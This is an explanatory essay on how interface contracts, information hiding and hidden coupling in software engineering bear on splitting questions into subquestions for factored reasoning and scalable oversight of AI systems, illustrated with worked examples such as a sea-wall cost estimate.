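# Interface contracts and hidden coupling in software, and their lessons for splitting reasoning tasks

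## Splitting a problem into parts that are solved separately

Factored reasoning answers a large question by splitting it into subquestions and giving each one to a different worker. A worker may be a person or an AI system, and sees only a small part of the whole. Whoever divides the task and assigns the parts is called the splitter. The method can go wrong even when no worker makes a mistake. Suppose a city wants to estimate the cost of running its buses on electricity. One worker prices the buses, assuming large batteries that charge overnight at the depot. Another prices the chargers, assuming small batteries that top up along the route. Both estimates are correct under their own assumptions, but their total is the cost of a fleet with both large batteries and chargers along the route, which nobody would build because the large batteries make those chargers unnecessary.

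Half a century ago, software engineers who divided up programs too large for one person found that parts which work alone may fail together. The ideas they developed in response bear on how people who supervise AI systems can divide a piece of reasoning so that correct parts add up to a correct answer.

### Factored reasoning and why overseers want it

The research non-profit Ought described the method in 2018 and called it "factored cognition". Its project description, *Factored Cognition*, starts from the questions that a person could answer in fifteen minutes at a computer. Ought then imagines that this person can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who are just as able and also have fifteen minutes each, but who run so fast that their answers come back at once. The person can then use up to 25 hours of additional work within the fifteen minutes. If each copy can also delegate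 100 tasks, the second layer adds up to 10,000 more fifteen-minute tasks, or 2,500 hours. Ought wanted to find out what such a tree could do if it kept growing, and which tasks would stay out of reach.

In the version for real people, each question gets its own workspace. The worker there can answer it or ask subquestions, each of which opens a new workspace for someone else. Answers pass back up the tree until the worker at the top can answer the original question. A question may contain a pointer, which is a reference to something too long to paste in, such as a book. The worker can open the pointer or pass it on. Apart from that, a worker knows only the question as written and the answers to their own subquestions. Ought chose this isolation deliberately. If nobody works for more than about fifteen minutes and nobody sees the whole problem, nobody can build up an unrecorded understanding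 of it, and the tree records the thinking that went into the answer.

Some questions are easy to split. A long multiplication breaks into smaller multiplications and a sum, and a rough estimate breaks into upper and lower bounds on the quantity's components. Ought also named a hard case at the outset, an exercise from the middle of a mathematics textbook. By that point a student has built up concepts and hunches from the earlier exercises, and a group of workers with fifteen minutes each would somehow have to put those into writing.

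Splitting a problem into parts appeals to overseers because they often cannot judge an AI system's final product, such as a research plan or a body of code that no supervisor has the time or skill to assess. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that let weaker supervisors check stronger systems. If the product is built from a tree of small steps, a supervisor can check one step, and enough supervisors can check them all, although nobody checks the whole. Ought's 2022 *Factored Cognition* primer contrasts process-based systems, in which people supervise the reasoning steps directly, with outcome-based systems, in which training optimises the system from end to end and people supervise only the final result.

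In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano based a training proposal called Iterated Distillation and Amplification on the same hope. A person with a set of AI assistants answers questions, developers train a new model to imitate the whole group, copies of that model become the next set of assistants, and the cycle repeats. The underlying idea is still current. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes task decomposition as a core strategy for scalable oversight, but notes that empirical validation in the field remains limited.

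Ordinary AI engineering also relies on splitting. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey of methods that spend extra computation while a language model is answering, sorts them by whether human designers fix the list of subtasks beforehand or a language model helps draw it up. For tasks that do not decompose easily, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) offers a method that leaves the task whole and divides the supervision among experts by field.

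*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) tested the checking half of the scheme with human participants. It used short structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw only one step, without the review or the rest of the argument. When participants judged the bare claim with no supporting argument, they did no better than chance at telling true from false. With one or two layers of argument to check, their combined verdicts beat that baseline across a range of settings, because participants picked out implausible steps in the arguments for false claims. Checking single steps can therefore catch some bad arguments, but it would have missed an argument whose steps all looked plausible and whose conclusion was still false.

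The scheme therefore depends on how each question is split. Suppose a splitter replaces a question Q with subquestions q₁ to qₙ and a rule f for combining their answers. Whenever a₁ to aₙ are correct answers to the subquestions, f(a₁, …, aₙ) must be a correct answer to Q. If this condition holds at every branching of the tree, correct answers at the leaves guarantee a correct answer at the root, and small checks are enough. If it fails at a single branching, every check below that point can pass while the answer above it is wrong. The condition is a property of the split, so a supervisor who inspects one worker's answer, however carefully, learns nothing about whether it holds.

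Rafael Harth addresses the same difficulty in a series of essays also titled *Factored Cognition*, where he tries to characterise what makes something "a subproblem" rather than "a part of a large problem". Ought never promised that the condition would hold. It claimed in 2018 that a bad result would at least have to come from a series of steps that people had endorsed. It considered this a much better starting point than the alternatives, but far from a guarantee.

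### Connections as assumptions

Software engineering has terms for most of this. A *module* is a part of a program that someone can write, check and replace separately from the rest. An *interface* is everything that the makers of one part learn about another part and may rely on. A *contract* states what a part assumes from others and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. *Hidden coupling* is a dependency between two parts that is missing from their stated interface. A *local check* covers only one part and its contract. An *integration failure* occurs when every part passes its own check but the combined result still fails.

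David Parnas, the computer scientist who did most to explain why this happens, first saw it happen over lunch at Philips Computer Industry, a Dutch start-up where he spent a year from 1969. *The Secret History of Information Hiding* (Parnas, 2002) describes the conversation. A colleague called Jan was building a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, and had to generate the code for opening a file. He asked Johan, the database expert, what opening a file meant. Johan drew the control block, the system's record of a file, on a napkin and showed where each address and control bit sat. Parnas told them they would be sorry, but could not explain why. Somebody punched two holes in the napkin and put it in a binder, and other members of the compiler team made copies.

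Months later the format of the control block changed, but nobody updated the napkin, so Jan's team kept building the compiler around the old layout. When the company put the compiler and the database system together, they did not work properly. Finding the cause took some time, and correcting the compiler took longer. After that, each change to the control block forced a change in both products. Parnas acknowledges that the compiler team needed some information about files and that he had nothing better to give them at the time.

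Parnas presented his diagnosis at a 1971 congress, in a paper titled "Information Distribution Aspects of Design Methodology". He observed that most people count only the visible connections in a program, such as the points where one part hands control to another, the values they pass, and the data they share. He thought this definition dangerously oversimplified and proposed another, which he repeated in a talk from the mid-1970s, *Methods for the Multi-Person Construction of Multi-Version Programs*: "The connections between modules are the assumptions which the modules make about each other." By this definition, the layout of the control block connected Jan's compiler to Johan's database as soon as Jan's team wrote code that depended on it, whatever the official description of either product contained.

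Parnas explained what he meant with two thought experiments. In the first, a programmer changes a module. The programmer may make only changes that violate no assumption other modules make about it, so anything that would force a change elsewhere is a connection, even if nobody has listed it. In the second, someone proves that the program is correct. For each module, the prover lists the properties it must guarantee and the properties it expects of other modules, then proves the guarantees by taking the expectations as axioms. The prover then uses the guarantees in the proof for the whole system. Parnas added that this saves work if and only if the two lists contain significantly less information than the full description of the programs.

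Both tests apply to subquestions almost unchanged. If revising one of a worker's working assumptions would force another answer to change, the two answers are connected. The proof test describes what an overseer hopes to do with a tree of questions: take a worker's stated assumptions as given, check that the answer follows, and use the answer higher up without reading the work behind it. As in software, the split gains little if a checker needs nearly everything the worker knew to judge the answer.

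The assumption that matters may also belong to the person who combines the answers. *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, a paper posted in 2013 about programs that reason with if-then rules, retells a story by Kim and Pearl. Mr Holmes hears from a neighbour that his burglar alarm is ringing. He remembers that an earthquake set it off last time, and on the drive home the radio reports an earthquake. The alarm had made both a burglary and an earthquake more likely, but once Holmes knows about the earthquake, which explains the alarm, a burglary becomes less likely. A rule that leads from "alarm" to "burglary" therefore cannot be applied in isolation, because how strongly the alarm suggests a burglary depends on what Holmes believes about earthquakes.

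In a question tree, combining correct answers can give a badly wrong result. In a made-up example, a burglary and an earthquake each have a 1 in 100 chance of happening on a given day, independently of each other, and an alarm rings if and only if at least one of them happens. The chance of an alarm is then 1 − 0.99², or 0.0199. One worker works out how likely a burglary is, given the alarm, and correctly answers 0.01/0.0199, or about 50 per cent. A second worker does the same for an earthquake and correctly gives the same answer. The asker wants the chance that both happened, multiplies the two answers and gets about 25 per cent. The true figure is 0.0001/0.0199, or about half of one per cent, so the asker's answer is about fifty times too high. Multiplying would be valid only if the two events were still independent given the alarm, which neither worker had promised. Checking each answer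 separately would not reveal the error, because both answers are correct.

Parnas traced unwanted connections between modules mostly to people knowing too much. Colyer (2016), in a summary of the 1971 paper, quotes his premise that a good programmer uses whatever information is available. A programmer who knows that another module keeps its list in sorted order will exploit that fact, and nobody can then safely change the order. Workers in a question tree have the opposite problem. Isolation keeps them from exploiting each other's details, but a worker whose question leaves something open still has to settle it with whatever seems sensible, which is how the two bus workers each came to invent a battery. Parnas also recognized this problem when he described the writer of specifications as walking a tightrope between too little information and too much.

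Parnas also had some evidence that modules written separately can work together. In the autumn of 1971 he divided a small indexing program into five modules and assigned four students to each. Each student worked alone from a written specification. If all twenty had succeeded, the modules could have been combined in 4⁵, or 1,024, ways. Five students produced modules that did not meet the specification, and the other fifteen modules allowed 192 combinations. Graduate students who knew nothing of the modules' internals tested 25 of these, and all 25 ran ("eventually", as Parnas put it in 2002). The students who wrote the modules did not know which combinations would be tested, so private agreements between them could not have helped.

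The result is encouraging, but the program was very small, and Parnas himself remarked that any new method works well when enthusiastic researchers apply it to a small problem. He also knew what an indexing program must do before he wrote the specifications, an advantage that someone splitting a problem seldom has. Someone who splits an open question does not yet know the answer, and may not know what the workers will need to assume until they are partway through the work. Can the person splitting the problem write those assumptions down before the work begins, and would doing so reveal the hidden ones?

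## Information hiding: choosing where to cut

Someone has to divide a problem into parts before anyone can write down what those parts assume about each other, and a poor division leaves far more assumptions to write down than a good one. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, showed this by dividing one small program in two ways, and argued that the division most programmers would choose was the worse of the two. In his alternative, information hiding, each module hides one design decision so that other modules do not depend on it.

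### One program, two designs

The program makes a keyword-in-context index, which lists a title under each of its words. It takes a list of lines and forms the "circular shifts" of each by repeatedly moving the first word to the end. "Pride and Prejudice" gives "and Prejudice Pride" and then "Prejudice Pride and". The program prints all the shifts, including the original lines, in alphabetical order. Parnas estimated that a good programmer could write it in a week or two, but he treated it as a large project because describing an actual large project thoroughly would have been impractical.

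The first design has a module for each stage of the work. *Input* reads the lines and stores them with four characters packed into each memory cell and a spare character at the end of each word. It also builds an index of where each line starts. *Circular Shift* builds a table with one entry per shift, giving the number of the original line and the address where the shift begins. *Alphabetizing* takes these tables and produces another table of shifts in the same format, but in alphabetical order. *Output* uses the sorted table and the stored lines to print the index. *Master Control* runs the other four in sequence and may handle error messages and memory space. Small-scale experiments suggested that most programmers would divide the task in roughly this way.

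The second design has six modules. *Line Storage* holds the lines, and other modules can reach them only by calling its functions. CHAR(r,w,c) returns character c of word w in line r, and WORDS(r) returns the number of words in line r. A programmer who uses these functions does not need to know whether the characters are stored four to a cell, one to a cell or outside main memory. *Input* reads the lines and calls Line Storage to store them. *Circular Shifter* offers similar functions for the circular shifts of the lines. It may keep a table of shifts or work out each character on request, and the caller cannot tell which. *Alphabetizer* provides ALPH, which must run first, and ITH(i), which returns the number of the shift that comes i-th in alphabetical order. *Output* prints the result, and *Master Control* does much the same job as before.

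Both designs work, and Parnas pointed out that they could even produce identical running programs, with the same data layout and algorithms. They differ in how they divide the work among people and in what each person has to know. To show this, he listed five decisions that might well change and traced which modules each change would affect.

| Decision that changes | First design: one module per stage | Second design: one hidden decision per module |
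|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all the lines in memory at once | Every module | Line Storage |
| Packing four characters into a cell | Every module | Line Storage |
| Keeping an index of the shifts instead of writing them out | Circular Shift, Alphabetizing, Output | Circular Shifter |
| Sorting the whole list once, before printing | Alphabetizing, Output | Alphabetizer |

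The last row involves an assumption about timing rather than a data format. It is sometimes better to spread the sorting over the time it takes to print the index. That change causes trouble under the first design because Output relies on the sorted table being complete before it starts.

The first design also makes it harder for groups to work separately. Its interfaces are the table layouts, which affect how efficiently the modules run, so the groups writing the modules have to design the layouts together. Under the second design, the groups mainly need to agree on the names of the functions and the number and types of their inputs. Formal contracts, which came into use later, add a good deal to that list, but the groups can still start their own work much sooner. The second design should also be easier to understand. A reader of the first design's Output module has to know something about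 the three modules before it, because parts of the tables make sense only to someone who knows how those modules work. Parnas thought the second design avoided this, though he called this a subjective judgment.

The second design can be slow. If every request for a character is a full function call, the program spends much of its time switching between modules. Parnas proposed a tool that would insert each function's code directly wherever the program used it, so that people could still write the functions as if they were separate.

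This argument rests on one example, and Parnas chose both the example and the changes. His design would have handled some other changes less well. If the printed index had to show a page number for every line, Input, Line Storage, Circular Shifter and Output would probably all need alterations. A second project gave him some better evidence. Parnas (1971), a technical report also titled *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, describes a translator for Markov algorithms, a notation in which a program is a list of rules for replacing one string of characters with another. One module stored the rules, one interpreted them, one manipulated the string, one selected the next rule, and two handled input and output. The designers had not set out to compare compilers, which translate a whole program before it runs, with interpreters, which carry out its instructions one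 at a time. They found that the same division worked for both, and that switching mainly affected the module for interpreting rules. The conventional divisions would have committed them to one or the other from the start.

### What the criterion asks for

Parnas tells designers to start with a list of "difficult design decisions or design decisions which are likely to change", then design each module to hide one of these decisions from the other modules. Several more familiar rules are similar to this one but not equivalent.

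Keeping modules small is not enough. Each module in the first design was small and simple enough for a programmer to understand thoroughly. Parnas observed in 1971 that choosing the number and size of modules does not determine where to divide the system. He noted that modular programming was popular among programmers, yet the systems people usually cited as problem cases were highly modular.

Turning each step of a flowchart into a module breaks the rule. Parnas traced the habit to how programmers learn their trade. He accepted that it had worked for programs of about 5,000 to 10,000 instructions, but called it "almost always incorrect" as a starting point for dividing a system. A decision such as the storage layout matters at every stage of processing, so if each stage is a module, every module depends on that decision. In the second design, almost everything the program does involves Line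 Storage, which does not correspond to any stage.

Restricting access is easy to confuse with hiding a decision. Many programming languages let the author of a module mark data as private, so that other modules can reach it only through approved functions. The Circular Shifter already restricted access in a similar way, and Parnas still found a design error in it. Its specification fixed the order of the shifts, with all the shifts of the first line before all those of the second, and the original line at the head of each group. The other modules did not need this order, and promising it ruled out a version that produced the shifts alphabetically from the start and left ALPH with nothing to do. The specification needed to promise only that every shift appears, that none appears twice, and that a function identifies the original line for any shift.

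Parnas treated having a hierarchy and being well divided as separate properties. A program has a hierarchy if its modules depend on each other in one direction only, so that the lower ones work without the higher ones. He noted that such a program could still have important design decisions in its interfaces, as the first design did. Factored reasoning gets a hierarchy automatically, because each worker depends only on the answers to their own subquestions. A tree of questions can therefore look well divided even when the cuts are in the wrong places.

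### Cutting a question around its contestable decisions

People are likely to split a question in the order they would think it through. Suppose a coastal town is deciding whether to build a sea wall. The obvious subquestions are how much the wall would cost and how much flood damage it would prevent, and the town can then compare the two. Both answers depend on how far the sea will rise, which is uncertain.

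Suppose the worker on cost expects a small rise and prices a two-metre wall at £40 million. The worker on damage expects a large rise, assumes the wall will be high enough, and finds that it would prevent £60 million of damage. The town concludes that it would gain £20 million. But if the rise is small, the wall prevents only £25 million of damage, and if the rise is large, the wall has to be three metres high and costs £75 million. The town loses £15 million either way, so the recommendation to build is wrong.

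A splitter who followed Parnas would start by listing the decisions that could reasonably go another way. One is the sea-level forecast. Another is the discount rate, which determines how much less a pound is worth the later it arrives. The first worker takes the forecast and reports p(h,t), the probability that the highest water in year t stands at height h. The second takes the discount rate and reports v(t), the value today of a pound in year t. The third estimates d(h,w), the damage done by water of height h when the wall has height w, with w = 0 for no wall. The fourth, an engineer, estimates c(w,t), the cost in year t of building and maintaining a wall of height w. The asker then works out the net benefit of each wall:

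B(w) = Σₜ v(t) · [ Σₕ p(h,t) · (d(h,0) − d(h,w)) − c(w,t) ]

For each year, the asker subtracts that year's costs from the damage the wall is expected to prevent and converts the result into today's money. The total over all the years is the net benefit. Only the first worker needs to forecast what the sea will do. The engineer prices walls of several heights without knowing which one the town will need, much as a programmer can call CHAR without knowing how Line Storage packs its characters. If the forecast changes, the first worker supplies a new table and the asker repeats the calculation, but the other three answers stay the same.

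As in the index program, hiding adds work. Here the engineer has to price several walls instead of one. The formula also contains a decision that was not on the list. It makes damage depend on the heights of the water and the wall but not on the year, so it treats a flood forty years from now as if the town will not have grown. The splitter made that decision, probably without noticing, when choosing the form of the third answer, and no worker is responsible for it.

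Nobody will maintain the sea-wall estimate as they would software, so "likely to change" needs another meaning here. The nearest equivalent is a decision that another competent worker, given the same question, might well have made differently. Forecasts, value judgments and interpretations of vague terms all qualify. Workers are also most likely to revise these decisions partway through, and a sceptical reviewer will want to vary them to see whether the conclusion still holds. For each decision, the splitter can count the answers that would have to change if it were made differently. The sea-level forecast affects both estimates in the first split and only one answer in the second. Parnas's other category, difficult decisions, applies unchanged, since it is better for one worker to settle a hard point than for three to attempt it separately.

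### Hidden complexity as a measure

Counting affected answers requires an existing list of decisions. Harth suggests a measure of a good decomposition that does not need one. He argues that the best decomposition hides the most complexity, because a short solution is what distinguishes a subproblem. By "solution" he means whatever information about the subproblem matters for the whole. An hour's thought about a chess position leaves a player with many scattered ideas that are hard to summarise. Studying a single bishop move may leave only the verdict that the move is terrible, and the player can then forget the analysis behind it.

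In Harth's software example, each piece of code becomes harder to write as the project around it grows. If an amateur can write 50 lines an hour, a program of 900,000 lines should take 18,000 hours, or six weeks for a hundred people working 30 hours a week, but he thinks it would take at least 20 times as long. If the project divides into three parts of 300,000 lines with simple interfaces, each team can work from short descriptions of the other two parts, and the total work grows almost in proportion to the program's size. He concedes that real divisions are seldom this clean and that finding one is part of the work.

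This measure is easy to misapply, because an answer's length on the page is a poor guide to how much the asker has to understand to use it correctly. For the sea wall, the first split looks better by length, since it returns two short figures, £40 million and £60 million, while the second returns several tables. But a cost of £40 million is useful only to someone who knows which forecast it rests on, so by Harth's definition the forecast is part of the solution, which is therefore longer than it looks. Some long answers, by contrast, are harmless. If two people each transcribe half of a recording, they return many pages, but whoever combines them only has to put one half after the other.

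### Concerns that no single division can contain

Information hiding works best when each design decision can be kept within one module. Tarr, Ossher and colleagues (1999) argue in *N Degrees of Separation* that any single way of dividing a program keeps some concerns together but scatters others across modules. Their example is a tool for working with programs made up of expressions, such as sums. Each kind of expression has its own module, which contains the code to evaluate, display and check it. Users then ask for the option of saving expressions in a database. To meet this one request, the programmers have to add functions for saving and retrieving to every module, along with extra code wherever a module reads or changes its data.

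Tarr and colleagues call this "scattering", and use "tangling" for the related problem of code for several purposes being mixed together in one module. If the designers had divided the tool by feature, saving could have had its own module, but each new kind of expression would have required additions to every feature. The objection is that some concern will cut across whichever split the designers choose, and they may not learn which one until somebody asks for a change. Tarr and colleagues call this the "tyranny of the dominant decomposition".

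In the second sea-wall split, no single part is responsible for deciding how cautious to be. A cautious forecaster errs towards a high water level, which favours building the wall, while a cautious engineer errs towards a high cost, which counts against it. The asker cannot tell which way the combined answer is biased.

Tarr and colleagues propose dividing the same system in several ways at once. Each of the overlapping pieces, called a "hyperslice", contains only the module fragments that concern one matter. For the original tool they use five hyperslices: the basic structure of expressions, display, evaluation, grammar checks and meaning checks. Programmers can then add saving as another hyperslice without altering the existing ones. A composition rule states which fragments in different hyperslices describe the same thing and how to merge them. Much of the difficulty moves into this rule.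 Tarr and colleagues accept that composition cannot be fully automatic, warn that too much separation is as bad as too little, and describe their work as largely unproven. In *The Shape of Things to Come*, Ossher and Tarr (2001) later applied the approach to evolving software with a tool called Hyper/J.

Someone splitting a question could use the idea with fairly little work. Once the workers on the sea wall have answered, another worker could read only what each of them wrote about uncertainty, a small part of the whole, and report whether they had treated it in the same way. However, the check would help only with concerns the splitter had thought of, and a list of decisions drawn up in advance has the same weakness.

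### What people need to know beyond the interface

Even a well-placed cut can keep people from learning what they need to know to work together. De Souza, Redmiles and colleagues (2004), in *How a Good Software Practice Thwarts Collaboration*, studied a project at a large American software company, where 57 people in five teams were building an application. One researcher spent eleven weeks on site, and the study drew on 15 interviews as well as meetings, emails and documents. The teams divided their work using application programming interfaces (APIs), the sets of functions through which one component uses another. A server team wrote most of the code behind the APIs, and a client team built the user interface that relied on it. A software architect supplied dummy versions of the functions that did just enough for the client team to start work immediately.

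The teams valued the independence this gave them, but the APIs kept changing, and news of the changes did not always reach everyone who relied on them. Developers began asking in weekly meetings whether a particular API was about to change. Integration caused enough trouble that the client and server teams added their own round of integration before the official one. Some server developers did not know who would use their code, and some client developers were reluctant to bother the people they depended on. In one case the server and infrastructure teams both relied on a component from elsewhere in the company without knowing about each other, and their work overlapped until an engineer noticed. A companion paper, *Sometimes You Need to See Through Walls* (De Souza, Redmiles and colleagues, 2004), describes the dilemma behind much of this. The developers wanted to define each API early so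 that people could work independently, but an API defined early was likely to change.

De Souza and colleagues studied one project, with no comparable project that did without APIs, so their study cannot show whether the APIs did more harm than good. Much of the trouble also had little to do with hiding design decisions. Parnas wanted programmers to keep a module's inner workings private, but his rule does not require them to conceal who depends on whom. The remedy that de Souza and colleagues suggest is consistent with that rule. They would combine records of which code calls which and who wrote it into a "social call-graph" that shows which developers depend on each other. A tool could then alert developers when someone changed an interface they relied on, but not when the change was purely internal.

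The splitter in a question tree already knows many of the dependencies and can pass them on. If the splitter tells the engineer that the town will compare the cost of the wall with fifty years of prevented damage, the engineer knows to include fifty years of maintenance without learning anything about the sea-level forecast. Duplicated work is harder to prevent, because workers can split their own questions further without the splitter knowing. The worker on damage might ask a subquestion about storms and get a different answer from the one somebody working for the forecaster has already given.

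Some of the integration trouble also arose because two teams can agree on exactly how to call a function and still have different ideas about what it will do. An API describes the form of a function's inputs and outputs, but de Souza and colleagues found that its users sometimes needed to know more about the code behind it. Coding agents in a later experiment likewise did better when they knew the internal data structure. Any such detail that the client code relied on was a connection in Parnas's sense.

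## What an interface contract guarantees

A contract goes further than an API by stating what must be true before a call and what will be true after it. This lets people prove properties of a whole program by checking its parts separately. But the proofs depend on conditions that are easy to overlook, and they establish less than the word "guarantee" suggests.

### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

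*An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) gave contracts a logical form, which programmers now usually write as {P} S {R}. It means that if the *precondition* P is true before program S starts, the *postcondition* R will be true when S finishes. For example, {x ≥ 0} y := x + 1 {y ≥ 1} is true of the instruction to set y to x + 1, but it doesn't cover negative values of x. The notation also doesn't guarantee that S will finish.

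An *invariant* is a condition that remains true each time a program repeats a step. Hoare illustrated it with a program that divides x by y to find the quotient q and the remainder r. The program starts with r = x and q = 0. As long as r is at least y, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. If x is 17 and y is 5, r goes from 17 to 12 to 7 to 2, while q goes from 0 to 3. At every stage x = r + y × q, and the program stops only when r is smaller than y. To prove the result is right for any number of rounds, someone only has to show that the equation is true at the start and that one round of subtraction preserves it.

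Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, turned these ideas into a method he called "design by contract". In *Applying "Design by Contract"* (1992), he compares a function call to hiring a courier in Paris. The customer must hand over a package that weighs at most 5 kg and measures at most two metres in any direction, and must pay 100 francs. The courier must then deliver it within four hours. If the package weighs 10 kg, the courier has no obligation to the customer.

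In software, the customer is the *client*, the code that makes the call, and the courier is the *supplier*, the function that does the work. If a precondition is false when the client makes the call, the bug is in the client, and if a postcondition is false when the function returns, the bug is in the supplier. Meyer also used invariants for classes, which are modules that combine data with the functions that work on it. A class invariant must be true when a program creates the data and whenever a function that other modules can call returns, but it may be false while a function is running. A tutorial by Eiffel Software treats a broken invariant as the supplier's fault.

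Assigning responsibility this way removes much duplicate checking. Many textbooks of the time recommended "defensive programming", in which every module checks its inputs even if the caller has already done so. Meyer objected that the extra checks are themselves code and can contain errors. He wanted either the client or the supplier to be responsible for each condition, never both. Often only the client can sensibly handle a problem. For example, the right response to an attempt to take an item from an empty pile depends on what the client is using the pile for, so it can't be built into a general-purpose module for storing piles of items.

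Meyer's "No Hidden Clauses" rule bears most directly on hidden coupling. A client that satisfies the stated precondition is entitled to the stated result, and the supplier may not require anything else. Meyer limited the rule to honest parties with a fully spelled-out contract, so it defines what a contract should achieve but doesn't help programmers find a clause they have left out.

Contracts also make parts replaceable. Hoare pointed out that programmers can always swap one subroutine for another that meets the same criterion of correctness. Meyer allowed a replacement to require less or guarantee more. A subcontractor who takes over from the courier may accept heavier packages or deliver them in two hours, but may not turn away a 4 kg package or take all day.

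### Checking a sequence one step at a time

Contracts allow separate checking because of a rule for joining two steps:

From {P} S₁ {Q} and {Q} S₂ {R}, infer {P} S₁; S₂ {R}.

If S₁ always leaves Q true, and Q is all that S₂ needs, then running S₁ followed by S₂ leads from P to R. S₁ can also guarantee more than S₂ needs. If S₁ guarantees that n is at least 5 and S₂ needs n to be at least 1, another of Hoare's rules allows them to be combined, because the guarantee implies the requirement.

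Suppose a chairperson has 60 minutes to share equally with n guests, and wants to know how long the guests will have between them. A three-line program works it out, with a condition before and after each line:

```
{n ≥ 0}
n := n + 1
{n ≥ 1}
share := 60 / n
{0 < share ≤ 60}
rest := 60 − share
{0 ≤ rest < 60}
```

The claim about the whole program is that if n starts at 0 or more, the guests end up with at least 0 but less than 60 minutes. Three smaller checks prove it. Adding 1 to a number of at least 0 gives a number of at least 1. Dividing 60 by a number of at least 1 gives a positive result no greater than 60. Subtracting that result from 60 leaves at least 0 and less than 60. Each check involves only one line and the conditions on either side of it, so three people could do them without seeing each other's lines.

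If a programmer later rounds the share to the nearest minute, the person who checks the middle line will find the mistake. With 200 people in the room, each share is 0.3 minutes, which rounds to zero and breaks the condition that follows. The checker does not need to know what the next line does with the share.

Somebody has to choose the intermediate conditions, and a poor choice can make a correct program fail its checks. Suppose the author had written only that the share is at most 60. The division would still pass its check, but the subtraction would fail, because a share of zero would leave the guests with the full 60 minutes. The program never produces a share of zero, but the person checking the subtraction knows only the stated condition.

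Hoare also expected proofs to expose some hidden dependencies. Computers of the time handled numbers too large to store in different ways. A machine might abandon the calculation, return the largest number it could hold, or wrap around to zero. Programmers often relied on one of these behaviours without noticing. Hoare argued that anyone who tried to prove such a program correct, using only facts true of every machine, would get stuck where the program depended on a particular machine's behaviour. This gives some support to the idea that contracts expose hidden assumptions, although in Hoare's account the attempt at a proof exposes them.

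### Parts that rely on each other

A similar rule applies to systems whose parts run at the same time. If part M₁ guarantees G whenever A holds, and part M₂ guarantees A, then together they guarantee G. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning. Suppose a bus depot guarantees that every bus will be charged by six in the morning if all the buses are back by midnight. If the timetable guarantees that they will be back by then, they will all be charged by six. The depot manager needs to know when the buses return but not which routes they take, so the assumption is much shorter than the full timetable.

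In practice, the timetable also relies on the depot, because the buses can complete their routes on time only if they leave fully charged. The depot guarantees charged buses if they return on time, and the timetable guarantees that they return on time if they are charged, but together these guarantees do not ensure that either happens. Suppose M₁ guarantees that x = 1 if y = 1, and M₂ guarantees that y = 1 if x = 1. If x and y are both 0, both guarantees hold, because neither condition is met. Likewise, the guarantees of the depot and the timetable both hold when the whole fleet is stranded with flat batteries.

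The argument can be repaired if the promises follow one another in time. Suppose every bus is charged on Monday morning. Under the timetable, they all return by Monday midnight, the depot charges them by Tuesday morning, and so on for every later day. This is proof by induction, which needs a starting case and a step that leads from each case to the next. The computer scientists Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy published an early version of the repair in 1981.

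Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, show which promises the repair works for. In their example, one program repeatedly copies the variable d into c, and another repeatedly copies c into d. Both variables start at 0. If each program's promise is to keep the variable it writes at 0 for as long as the other variable is 0, both will stay at 0 forever, because the first program to change its variable would break its promise while the other variable was still 0.

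Now suppose the promises are that c will eventually equal 1 if d eventually does, and that d will eventually equal 1 if c eventually does. The same two programs satisfy these contracts too, but c and d stay at 0 for ever. Neither program breaks its promise at any moment, so the argument has no first violation to rely on. Abadi and Lamport note that the reasoning is easiest when the assumptions are *safety properties*, which can become false only through a violation at a particular instant. This is true of "always 0" but not of "eventually 1".

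In Abadi and Lamport's contracts, guarantee M must remain true for at least one step longer than assumption E. This condition is stronger than the more obvious one they had used in earlier work, "if assumption E is true throughout, then guarantee M is true throughout". Under the earlier form, a part could break its guarantee first and still satisfy the contract because the other part broke the assumption later. A depot could excuse its failure to charge the buses on Tuesday by pointing to a late return on Wednesday.

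Abadi and Lamport also give an example of mutual reliance that works. Two processes look for the largest number that divides both a and b. The process that controls a subtracts b from it whenever a is larger, and the process that controls b does the reverse. If a is 12 and b is 18, b falls to 6, then a falls to 6, and they stop. In a more realistic version, each process copies the other's number before subtracting, and the copy could be out of date by the time the process uses it. The process for a therefore relies on b staying the same whenever a is larger, which it does because the other process changes b only when b is larger. The process for b relies on the matching fact about a, and neither needs to know anything else about the other.

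A splitter could easily receive a circular pair of answers. Suppose two countries have troops on their shared border, and a splitter asks whether the troops will leave. One worker reports that the northern country will withdraw if the southern one does, and another reports that the southern country will withdraw if the northern one does. These reports could both be correct even if the troops stay, just as x and y can both remain at 0, so the splitter shouldn't conclude that the troops will leave. But if the workers instead report that each country will attack only if the other had attacked by the previous day, and neither has attacked so far, the splitter can conclude that neither will.

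Induction over time cannot justify circular answers when neither answer comes before the other. For example, one worker might judge a witness reliable because her account matches her brother's, while another judges the brother reliable because his account matches hers. The splitter needs evidence about one witness that does not depend on the other. The workers are unlikely to notice the problem, because each sees only one of the two judgments.

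A valid rule may be unable to prove a true statement. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* examines rules that engineers had used successfully to verify large systems, and finds that several cannot prove certain true statements about two components working together. Most of these are statements that something will eventually happen. A failed check may therefore reflect a limitation of the rule rather than an error in the answer. Splitting a proof can also take more work than it saves, and Lamport titled another of his papers *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder*.

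### A correct proof of the wrong thing

These rules establish only that a combined system meets its stated contract, which may omit something that matters or fail to describe what anyone wanted. If somebody replaces the middle line of the chairperson's program with "share := 60", the new line meets its contract, because 60 is greater than 0 and no greater than 60. All three checks pass even though the chairperson talks for the whole hour, because the conditions never required the shares to be equal.

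Hoare's division program has a similar gap. Its contract has no precondition, so it allows y to be 0, in which case the program subtracts 0 from r forever. Hoare's proof remains valid because it covers only runs that finish. He described the condition he had proved as necessary but not sufficient for correctness. His rules also assumed that evaluating an expression has no side effects. A side effect, such as changing data elsewhere in the program, would create a dependency outside the contract.

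Hoare thought the most important property of a program was whether it does what its user intends. His method could establish this if the user could state those intentions precisely as conditions on the program's variables. That is feasible for a division program but much harder for a question such as whether a town should build a sea wall, where part of the work is deciding what would count as a good answer.

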